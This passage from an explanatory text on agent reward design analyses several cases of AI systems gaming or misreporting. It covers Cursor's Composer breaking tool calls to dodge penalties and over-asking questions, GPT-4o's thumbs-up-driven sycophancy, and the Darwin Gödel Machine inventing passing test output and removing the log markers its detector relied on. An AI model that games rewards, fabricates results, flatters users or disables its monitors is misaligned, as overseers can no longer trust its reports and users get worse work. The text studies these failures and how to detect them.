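| Fix the bug | 0.4 | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| Submit | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.4** |

An agent that submitted the original code immediately would also get −0.4. Only the final reward for a correct fix therefore determines which run scores higher overall. The step rewards can still speed up learning, because the agent gets the +0.6 at the step where it fixes the bug.

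*HarnessMDP* (2026) applies this proof to a controller for an agent's harness. Adding potential-based rewards lowers the expected score of every policy (way of choosing actions) by the same constant, so the best policy stays the best. But the paper's experiments set all the potentials to zero, so they don't show whether such rewards speed up learning.

The same idea could have fully closed the Stanford loophole. A designer who wants the agent to test its code after each edit can add 0.02 to the potential whenever the current code has been tested. The first test run then earns 0.02, repeating it earns nothing, and the next edit takes the 0.02 away. The students' version gave the 0.02 without taking it back, so the agent could still earn rewards by repeatedly editing and testing.

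With γ below 1, a single step in a loop can give a positive shaping reward. For example, if Φ = −0.5 and γ = 0.9, staying in the same state gives a reward of 0.9 × (−0.5) − (−0.5) = 0.05. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this doesn't break the guarantee. The discounted shaping rewards still add up to the same total for every policy, so looping brings no overall gain.

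Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of step reward may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows something more about the task. Their guarantee for potential-based rewards covers only the best possible policy, which limited training may not find. These rewards also preserve any flaw in the final reward. If deleting the tests counts as passing them, the agent still has as much reason to delete them.

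The potentials cancel only if training adds up the rewards unchanged, and some methods for training language models don't do this. The method that Modecrua and colleagues used, for example, rescales the rewards separately at each position in a run, so the gain from a repair may no longer match the loss from breaking the code. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from groups of runs and uses the changes in potential to assign credit to individual steps. This may be useful, but the 1999 proof doesn't automatically apply to it.

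### Correcting one step in Composer 2.5

Another limitation of rewards alone is that they can only reinforce actions the model tries. A written correction can point to a better action. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company used such corrections to train its coding model, whose runs can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

Cursor gives the example of a model that calls a tool that doesn't exist. The environment returns "Tool not found", and the model continues with valid calls. One mistake among hundreds of calls barely affects the final reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it. The targeted method works like this:

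1. The developers insert a short hint just before the mistake, such as a reminder that lists the available tools.
2. The model recalculates its probabilities for that message with the hint in view. This version acts as the teacher.
3. The model without the hint acts as the student. Training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's, for that message only.
4. The final reward still applies to the whole run.

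Suppose that without the hint, the model gives the missing tool a probability of 70% and a valid alternative 20%. With the hint, these become 2% and 90%. Training moves the first pair towards the second, so that the model is more likely to choose a valid tool without the hint. The loss is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

The teacher is the same model with extra information, so the method doesn't need a stronger model. But it can only teach what the model would already do if reminded, and someone has to find the mistake and write a correct hint. Finding the mistake is easy when the error message appears right after it. It is harder in the clinic example, where the hint would have to go at step 3 but the first visible failure came at step 15. Cursor says it also used the method for coding style and communication, but doesn't explain how it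 located the mistakes or measure how much the method helped.

According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the final reward in Composer 2.5's training covered brevity and elegance as well as success, and the model found ways to hack it. For some tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a program and used the existing tests to check whether the model could rebuild it. In one case, the model worked out the deleted function's signature (its name, inputs and outputs) from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor found both cases with monitoring agents.

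### Model judges and failed runs

Many tasks have no automatic test, and tests can be wrong, as the audit of BFCL showed. Developers can instead rely on users' reactions or have a language model judge the trace. A model judge may score failed work as a success because the agent describes it confidently.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, measured how often this happens. They also tested a method called RubricForge, which builds the judge's rubric from runs with known outcomes:

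1. The judge starts with a generic rubric and scores a set of runs.
2. A model reads the runs that the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and revises the rubric.
3. The system keeps the version that agrees best with the true outcomes of a second set of runs.
4. The rubric then stays fixed, and the judge applies it to new runs without seeing their outcomes.

The main test used 62 customer-service runs from τ-bench, 52 that failed and 10 that succeeded. The same 7-billion-parameter model served as both agent and judge.

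| Judge | Failed runs it passed (of 52) | Successful runs it passed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 9 (17%) | 2 |
| Generic rubric plus four labelled examples | 17 (33%) | 3 |
| RubricForge | 6 (12%) | 2 |

On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the generic judge passed 23 of 47 failed runs and RubricForge passed 22. The problem was much more common there, and the new rubric hardly helped.

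Quinn and colleagues say that RubricForge passed failed τ-bench runs about half as often as the other judge. But RubricForge passed six failed runs and the other judge passed nine, so the reduction is a third. The difference is also only three runs. If the two judges were equally good, all three disagreements would favor the same judge about a quarter of the time.

The three runs do show the kind of mistake that a better rubric could prevent. In one, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amounts didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. The generic judge passed this run. RubricForge failed it, but mainly cited a criterion about customer authentication, which wasn't the problem. A judge can therefore reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and an improvement loop that acted on that reason would try to fix authentication instead of the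 false confirmation.

Neither judge would make a good reward. Only two of the eight runs RubricForge passed (25%) had actually succeeded, so a loop that trained on them would learn from three failures for every success. The generic judge passed 11 runs, of which two (18%) had succeeded. Picking runs at random would find a success about 16% of the time.

Quinn and colleagues argue that marking a failed run as a success is a more serious error than marking a successful run as a failure, which only leads to a retry. That makes sense when a developer is deciding whether to release an agent. In a training loop, marking successful runs as failures also matters, because the loop would discard or penalise eight of the ten successes.

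A stronger judge would probably do better on both counts, though Quinn and colleagues didn't test one. In the SWE-Gym experiment, Wang and Ammanabrolu used two models, including GPT-4.1, to write tests and reward the agent for its progress on them. The trained agents scored 7.2% and 9.3%, well below the 22% for the agent rewarded for the share of real tests it passed, though the doubt about what these figures measure applies here too.

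Building a rubric from known outcomes requires some labelled runs. Developers can leave a few of these out when building the rubric, then use them to count how many failures the judge passes and how many successes it fails. They should repeat this check with new runs as the agent changes, because the agent may learn to fool the judge.

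## Cursor Composer and GPT-4o: users' reactions as a training reward

Besides using tests and model judges, companies with popular products can score a model's outputs by how users react to them. For example, they can record whether a programmer keeps or deletes an edit, or whether someone chatting with an assistant clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on reactions like these, and OpenAI added them to the reward for a 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. In both cases the model learned something its developers didn't want. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which have published explanations but few numbers.

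### How a keypress becomes a reward

Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, its autocomplete model. Tab predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tab shows a suggestion and the user accepts it | +0.75 |
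| Tab shows a suggestion and the user rejects it | −0.25 |
| Tab shows nothing | 0 |

If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows no suggestion when p is lower. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

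Training then follows the policy gradient:

∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) · R(s, a)]

J is the average reward, π(a | s) is the model's probability of taking action a in situation s, and R is the reward for that action. ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the weights. As in GRPO, positive numbers make an action more likely and negative ones make it less likely. Records with a reward of 0 and records that the developers leave out have no effect.

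The formula requires on-policy data, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones. That seems like an improvement for users, although they may still accept incorrect code.

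GitHub's Copilot, at least in 2022, filtered its suggestions instead. According to Jain, a small separate model scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language, and Copilot hid any that scored below 15%. This kind of filter is part of the harness and doesn't change the main model.

The reward also depends on what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reproduction of Cursor's method, in which a plug-in logs a rejection if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who stops to answer the phone can therefore train the model against a good suggestion.

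### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is harder to score than Tab, because it is an agent that edits files, runs commands and holds a conversation. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the loop that Cursor was using in March 2026:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer, and the app records how users respond to it.
2. The company turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
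3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the loop starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The rewards are noisy, and each update needs a large batch of records to make progress.

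The main argument for training on live users is that they are hard to simulate. Developers usually train coding models in artificial environments, which can reproduce a computer quite faithfully but reproduce the person giving the instructions much less accurately. A model can play the user, but any errors in its behaviour become errors in the training.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The company reported three changes:

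| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These are Cursor's own figures, and no independent group appears to have checked them. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, any margin of error, or whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. That last omission matters a lot for the second row. If 10% of users had been sending dissatisfied follow-ups, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to 9.7%, while a fall of 3.13 points would bring it to 6.9%.

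The first two measures are reactions of the kind the loop trains on. Cursor hasn't published the reward formula, so it isn't clear how much these measures overlap with it. If they are part of the reward, the test shows that training raised what it was meant to raise, but it is weaker evidence that the code got better. Code can stay in a project because nobody reviewed it, or be removed because the customer changed their mind, whatever its quality.

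The five-hour cycle is also too short to capture an edit's later consequences. Users typically respond within an hour of an edit. If they keep it that day and it causes a crash the following week, it would probably still count as a success.

### Which users the loop learns from

Cursor's users can opt out of having their data used for training by turning on Privacy Mode, according to the company's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* as it stood in June 2026. With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may store and train on their code, prompts and actions in the editor. Some of the companies that run models for Cursor may also temporarily store inputs and outputs to improve performance.

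Even in Privacy Mode, model providers, including Cursor, may scan requests for abuse and store the ones they flag. Users who supply their own key for an outside model still send their requests through Cursor's servers.

These terms predate Cursor's change of ownership. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in November.

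The opt-out also affects which users Composer learns from. A user in the Cursor forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)* quotes a statement on the company's security page that more than half of all users had Privacy Mode on. If that still holds, the rewards come from a minority of users. Businesses with confidential code are probably more likely to opt out, so the model may learn less about what they want.

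### Broken tool calls that cost nothing

Privacy Mode removes records at the user's choice. Cursor also used to remove some records because of what the model did, which caused the first of the two problems Jackson and colleagues describe.

Some of Composer's tool calls are invalid, for example because a required field is missing. Cursor originally discarded these examples from training. Its reasons aren't public, but this looks like ordinary data cleaning, because an invalid call never runs and has no result to score. Discarding them also meant that Composer could avoid a negative reward for a failed attempt by making an invalid call instead, and it began doing so on tasks where it was likely to fail.

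Jackson and colleagues write that Composer figured this out and broke the calls deliberately, but training can produce the same behaviour without the model reasoning about rewards. Cursor hasn't published its algorithm, so the following example is only an illustration.

On one type of hard task, a model makes an honest attempt 98% of the time and a broken tool call 2% of the time. Each action has a weight, and its probability is its share of the total weight. The honest attempts all fail and get a negative reward, and each round of training cuts their weight by a fifth. The developers discard the broken calls, so their weight never changes.

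| Training rounds | Weight of honest attempts | Weight of broken calls | Probability of a broken call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 2 | 2% |
| 10 | 10.5 | 2 | 16% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 2 | 64% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 2 | 94% |

Training never rewards broken calls here. They become more likely only because training makes honest attempts less likely, and the probabilities must add up to 1. On easy tasks, honest attempts earn positive rewards, so the same process makes broken calls rarer. The habit would therefore develop mainly on tasks the model usually fails, which fits what Cursor saw.

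The strength of the effect depends on the training method. GRPO gets no signal when every attempt at a task fails, but it needs several attempts at each task, and users of a live product normally make each request once. A system that instead compared each response with the average over all requests would penalise attempts at hard tasks, because they usually score below that average.

Cursor fixed this by keeping broken tool calls in the training data as negative examples. In the illustration, giving a broken call the same penalty as a failed attempt would hold the broken call's probability at 2%, because the weights of both would shrink at the same rate. If some honest attempts succeeded, the weight of honest attempts would shrink more slowly, and broken calls would become rarer.

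Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found this problem. Counting the discarded records for each version of the model would probably have revealed it, because the number would have grown as the behavior became more common. The same count is useful wherever developers filter their training data. For example, if developers drop every run that times out, their agent has the same incentive to stall on hard tasks.

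### Questions in place of risky edits

The second problem came from the reward itself, not from missing records. Part of Composer's reward comes from the edits it makes, and the model isn't penalized for code it doesn't write, so it learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky.

Some of this is welcome, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, and an agent that edits too eagerly is annoying to work with. Tab can also avoid a penalty by showing nothing, which earns 0, but a suggestion earns more than that on average when its chance of being accepted is above 25%. Because of a quirk in Composer's reward, its incentive to avoid editing never reversed, and Jackson and colleagues say that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not changed the reward.

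They don't explain what the quirk was. One hypothetical reward that would have this effect gives 0 for an edit the user keeps and −1 for one the user rejects. The table compares this reward with Tab's numbers.

| Chance that the user keeps the edit | Expected reward with Tab's numbers | Expected reward with penalties only | Reward for asking a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.65 | −0.10 | 0 |
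| 50% | +0.25 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.15 | −0.90 | 0 |

With Tab's numbers, the model does best by editing in the first two cases and asking in the third. With only penalties, asking is always better, even when the edit is almost certainly right.

Cursor caught the problem through monitoring, and its post includes a chart of how often Composer made edits over time. The company then changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour but hasn't published the new version.

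A team that monitored only users' reactions to edits could easily have missed this. Suppose users make 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones, and they keep 95% of the edits on the easy requests and 50% on the hard ones. If the agent always edits, users keep 77 of its 100 edits. If it edits only on the easy requests and asks questions on the hard ones, users keep 57 of 60 edits, or 95%. The share of edits kept rises by 18 points, even though users keep 20 fewer edits.

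The same doubt applies to the A/B result for Composer 1.5. Cursor reports that more edits stayed in the codebase, but not how many edits each version made. Cursor may have run the test after fixing the reward, in which case the figures could be sound. Also publishing the number of edits and questions would resolve the doubt.

### How thumbs-up data affected GPT-4o

In Composer's case, the flaws were in how Cursor turned reactions into rewards. With GPT-4o, the reactions themselves were part of the problem.

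OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which can include exploiting the quirks of the people who rate the answers. By that definition, sycophancy is a form of reward hacking whenever approval is the reward.

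OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 and gave far more detail about the training.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards, some for correct or safe answers and others for answers that users like. The weight of each reward affects how the model behaves. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

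OpenAI hasn't published the rewards or their weights, but an invented example shows how such a change can alter which answer gets the higher total reward. Someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on the reward from users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on users' clicks | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Answer that training favours |
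|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 | Frank |
| 25% | 0.73 | 0.60 | Frank |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 | Flattering |

Training stops favouring the frank answer when the clicks have a weight of about 43%. Below that, the clicks only narrow the gap, so a developer who tried a modest weight might see nothing wrong. Several modest changes could then pass the threshold together. OpenAI describes something similar. It tested its changes separately, found that each looked beneficial, and then combined them.

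How much the clicks contributed is still uncertain. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and says only that each change may have played a part. The update also used fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI could isolate the effect of the clicks by training the same update without them and comparing the two models, but neither post reports such a test.

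The posts also differ about how new this use of clicks was. In the first, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a regular part of how it teaches its models. In the second, it says the April update introduced this data as an additional reward. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the data in some other way, but it doesn't say so.

### Why the tests and the trial users missed it

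OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release, and the results of its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published model guidelines discourage sycophantic behavior. OpenAI also hadn't yet made research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, part of its release process.

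The A/B test also looked good, because the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had been trained partly on the same kind of clicks. A model that had learned to attract approval would probably do well on this test whether or not its answers had improved, so the result added little independent evidence.

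OpenAI needed a measure separate from users' approval, such as whether the model would tell someone that their plan was bad. A larger A/B test would only have measured approval more precisely, and might have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive numbers over their impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

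The testers' doubts seem more persuasive in hindsight than they could have at the time. A company that cancelled a release whenever someone felt uneasy would rarely release anything. But a vague complaint from an expert is a good reason to look closer, and it would have taken little effort to read a sample of conversations in which users had asked for an opinion.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

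By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could change the prompt quickly because it is part of the harness, but removing what the model had learned required going back to older weights.

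OpenAI also announced changes to its process:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- Problems with a model's behaviour could block a release, even when the A/B results looked good.
- Some users could opt in to try new models early and give direct feedback.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Training would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

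OpenAI announced these plans within days of the rollback, and neither post could show whether it would carry them out. The second plan addresses the failure most directly. OpenAI's testers had already warned it about the model, and it released the model anyway, so more testing alone might not have changed the outcome.

Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than an immediate click, because people may come to regret following bad advice. But it is still a proxy, since someone who depends on a flattering assistant might remain satisfied for years, and emotional over-reliance was one of the harms that worried OpenAI. Long-term satisfaction also takes longer to measure, so a loop that runs every few hours can't make much use of it.

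### Do real users make reward hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live users makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. The risk is bigger because the model can exploit any part of the system that collects reactions and turns them into rewards. But while a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, real users have work to finish and will notice that their problem hasn't been solved, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw in the system.

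The GPT-4o episode supports part of this argument. OpenAI's offline tests missed the problem, but the company recognised it three days after the release began. About 500 million people used the product each week, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says that users complained about how obsequious the model had become. Without real users, the problem might have lasted much longer.

But the users' clicks hadn't exposed the flattery. They had probably helped cause it, and the users in the A/B test approved of the result. OpenAI says that after the release it was monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, but it doesn't say exactly which evidence changed its mind. At least some of that evidence came from people explaining what was wrong in their own words, and staff had to interpret it. A loop that used only the reward would have counted the update as a success.

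Jackson and colleagues make their claim on the condition that the reward captures what users really want. If it does, raising it makes the model better by definition. But reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want, so the argument offers little reassurance about the cases that matter. Users are likely to expose a hack that annoys them, but one that pleases them raises the reward.

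Cursor's own examples don't show users catching the hacks either. Users whose tasks ended in a broken tool call had good reason to be dissatisfied, but Cursor had discarded those records, so their reactions couldn't affect training. Cursor found through monitoring that the model was asking too many clarifying questions. Neither discovery appears to have started with a complaint, although users may have complained without Cursor mentioning it.

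Still, the argument is probably stronger for code than for conversation. A programmer can run an edit and see whether it works, and most bad edits cause trouble fairly soon. Someone who asks whether to leave their job may not find out for months whether the advice was good, and may never connect the outcome with the assistant. The argument is weaker for coding problems that take a long time to show up, such as security holes or code that is hard to maintain, because a user could be happy with the edit throughout the five-hour cycle.

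Fast cycles also leave less time to notice a problem. OpenAI took about three days to recognise a fault that many users found obvious. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release 14 more versions in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before. To undo the damage, Cursor would have to find the last good version and decide which of the records since then were safe to use.

Cursor expects the feedback to change as its agents take on longer tasks. Users might return only every few hours, so there would be fewer reactions, but each would be a judgement on finished work. An edit that only looks right at first should then be less likely to earn a good score. It would also be harder to tell which of several hundred steps led to a reaction. Cursor has since tried to reduce this problem in Composer 2.5 with written corrections at individual steps.

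## The Darwin Gödel Machine and other agents that altered their own records

Training changed the weights of Composer and GPT-4o, but not the software that recorded users' reactions. An agent that rewrites its own harness can change how its work is logged, because the harness often contains the logging code. Its score can then rise simply because the log is wrong.

In 2025, researchers saw the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding system that edits its own program, alter its own records. A 2026 audit reported similar changes to records in five systems, but its counts come from a language model and probably include a fair number of false alarms.

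### An archive of agents that edit themselves

The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test on a coding benchmark. Their system, the DGM, starts with one simple agent and builds up an archive of modified versions:

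1. The system picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises a version's chance of selection, and having many working offspring lowers it.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new version.
4. The new version attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on SWE-bench the strongest versions attempt 200 in total.
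5. The system adds every version that still works to the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The agent's language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, stays the same throughout. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it attempted, up from 20.0% for the original agent. Its improvements included a more precise editing tool and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best.

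The 50.0% isn't a held-out score, because the system used the same tasks to compare versions, and such scores can be too high. In a second run, on a set of programming exercises called Polyglot, the best version scored 38.0% on the 50 exercises used in the search but 30.7% on the full set, while the original agent scored about 14% on both. Still, much of the improvement seems real, because the version that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its development.

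An agent in the DGM can edit its own prompts, tools and logging code, but not the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

### A record of tests that never ran

When the input to Claude 3.5 Sonnet became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one example, the agent had changed database code in Django, a web framework, and needed to test it. It ran no tests, but wrote a test command and output showing that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds. It then explained what each test had supposedly checked and why they had finished so quickly.

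The false output then became part of the agent's context. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, explains that the agent later believed its changes had passed all the tests.

The step format from the billing example has separate fields for the command and the environment's response. Here the model had written both the command and the response. In a plain transcript, the invented result would look much the same as a real one, so a record needs to show which program produced each piece of text.

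Sakana AI's description of this as the DGM hacking its reward function doesn't fit very well, because SWE-bench runs its own tests on the finished code, and an invented result can't make a broken fix pass. If anything, an invented result would lower the score, because the agent has no reason to keep repairing code that appears to work.

The false record could also do damage elsewhere in the loop, because the DGM reads these logs to choose its next feature and can't tell from a log of passing tests that the agent skipped them. A model judge could make the same mistake. One judge passed a customer-service agent because it said it had booked a flight, when the booking had failed.

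### Removing the markers

Zhang and colleagues then tried to use the DGM to fix the problem. They ran a separate search that scored each version on how well it avoided inventing tool use. They tested each version on only three SWE-bench tasks, reasoning that a problem in one task would probably appear in others.

On each task, a version could earn up to 1 point for no invented tool use in its logs. It could earn up to 1 more point for using tools in all its calls to the model, but only if it had met the first condition. The second requirement presumably stopped versions from succeeding by avoiding tools. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

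The harness wrote markers into the log whenever a tool ran. A model that imitated the log would copy the markers too, so the detector looked for them in the model's own text. Zhang and colleagues told the agent not to change the markers and hid the detector's code from it while it modified itself.

The search ran for 150 rounds and produced two promising versions:

| | Version 96 | Version 114 |
|---|---|---|
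| Score (maximum 2) | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| What changed | Better logging of tool calls, then removal of invented results from the model's text | The log no longer contained the markers |
| Invented tool use | Partly fixed | Not fixed |

Version 114 got its perfect score after only two modifications. Its log had no markers for the model to copy, so the detector found nothing. The detector couldn't distinguish this version from an agent that had stopped inventing results.

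A loop that kept only the highest-scoring version would have kept version 114. The two versions' average scores over three tasks differ by only 0.33 points, which is equivalent to one point on one task.

Even version 96 only partly solved the problem. Deleting an invented result keeps it from misleading the agent later, but doesn't by itself make the agent run the tests.

A simple check outside the agent could have exposed version 114 automatically by counting the real tool calls and comparing that number with the number of markers in the log. Many calls and no markers would mean that the detector wasn't working, and the version should then get no score. Missing evidence also helped the agent in Cursor's first problem with Composer, where a broken tool call left no record in the training data and so carried no penalty.

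It is unclear why the agent removed the markers. Its edit replaced them with structured entries listing each tool's name, input and result, which is arguably a better log format. A programmer who didn't know about the detector might have made the same change in good faith. But the agent had explicit instructions to leave the markers alone, and the search rewarded the edit regardless of the reason for it. A search over 150 modifications can find an edit that breaks the detector even if no version of the agent tries to break it.

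Hiding the checking functions from the agent seems to have reduced this kind of hacking somewhat. Zhang and colleagues say it was more frequent when the agent could read those functions, though they give no rates. Hiding them didn't prevent it, because the agent could still change the code that produced the scorer's evidence.

### What the lineage record showed

The DGM's archive stores each version's parent and the exact code change between them. Version 114 got a perfect score after two modifications to the original agent, and the archive shows that the second one removed the markers. Sakana AI says this record made the problem quick to detect.

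The history of code changes exposed the problem with version 114 because it recorded the agent's edits to its own logging. The score alone would have made that version look like the best result of the search, and its run logs wouldn't have helped much because the evidence was missing from them.

Version 114 was an easy case, however, because a perfect score after only two changes is suspicious and two changes don't take long to read. A version that improved slightly after 40 changes would attract less attention and take much longer to check.

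Zhang and colleagues also reviewed the changes in their main runs. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour and concluded that the changes were mainly aimed at improving coding. A later audit of the DGM's released records used a broader definition of a problem, and its findings were much less reassuring.

### An audit of five systems

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, used a language model to look for harness tampering in the published records of the DGM and four other systems. Each finding gets two labels. The first is the role of the affected code:

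- **Execution** sets up and runs a version of the agent.
- **Evaluation** turns its output into a score or verdict.
- **Selection** decides which versions to keep.
- **Recording** saves results, versions and decisions.
- **Propagation** passes versions, notes or other records to later rounds.

The second label is the obligation that the edit breaks. The examples in this table are invented:

| Obligation | What must be true | Example of a breach |
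|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A score measures what it claims to measure | A score for correctness goes up with the length of the answer |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | The log gives an accuracy of 100% when it was 60% |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows the required procedure | The loop keeps a version without the required retest |
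| Authorization and access boundaries | The agent stays within its permissions | A version reads the held-out tasks |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files keep their contents | A version alters a test file that it should leave alone |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each result has the right source | The log credits one version with another's score |
| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing | An average leaves out the failed runs |

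Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a large, mostly harmless change in which two lines replace the agent's real accuracy with a perfect score just before the system saves it. Those lines fall under the recording role and break the obligation of representational fidelity. Removing the DGM's markers would probably count as recording too. But the audit covered only each system's main runs, so its DGM findings probably don't include version 114.

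### How accurate is the auditor?

Nobody had verified which edits in the real records were tampering, so the audit needed test cases with known answers. Wang and colleagues took real code changes from the DGM, AFlow and HyperAgents and had GPT-5.6 Sol plant pairs of edits in them. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose, but only one broke an obligation.

The pairing matters because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all the planted tampering. If the harmless edits had come from another source, an auditor could have scored well just by recognising the model's coding style. People also checked a subset of the cases.

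In the harder of two tests, an auditor received a whole code change and had to find the lines with tampering. These are some of the results:

| Auditor | Planted tampering found | Planted harmless edits flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
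| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

The trained Qwen model found most of the tampering only because it flagged nearly everything. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Luna for the real records because it did fairly well at about 3% of Sol's cost. When they showed Luna particular lines and asked whether those were tampering, it was right 89.6% of the time, so finding a suspicious edit seems harder than judging one.

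### What it found in real runs

The audit covered five systems. ADAS and AFlow search for better agent designs and workflows. HyperAgents can change its search procedure as well as its agents. ScientistOne is an automated research system whose agents edit the files and settings they work with, though it doesn't evolve its own harness.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Prominent role, with its share of findings |
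|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Execution, 42% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Evaluation, 59% |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording, 30% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Execution, 41% |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Evaluation, 38% |

In the DGM, 30% of the 166 findings is about 50 edits to code that logs results or keeps track of the agent's state.

These are counts of what a model flagged, and they may be far from the true rates. The false-alarm rate of 6.3% applies to each planted harmless edit, but one iteration can contain many edits. If an iteration had ten harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be:

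1 − 0.937¹⁰ ≈ 48%

Three such edits would give 18%, which is about AFlow's whole rate. The real problem is probably smaller, because the planted harmless edits were designed to resemble tampering and ordinary code should cause fewer false alarms. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, which lowers the reported rates. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's predictions by hand and describe this in a supplement, but the percentages in the table include all findings, confirmed or not.

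The role labels are even less certain. Luna identified the right role in only 40.2% of all the planted tampering cases, or roughly 54% of the cases it found. The DGM's true share of recording problems could therefore be well above or below 30%.

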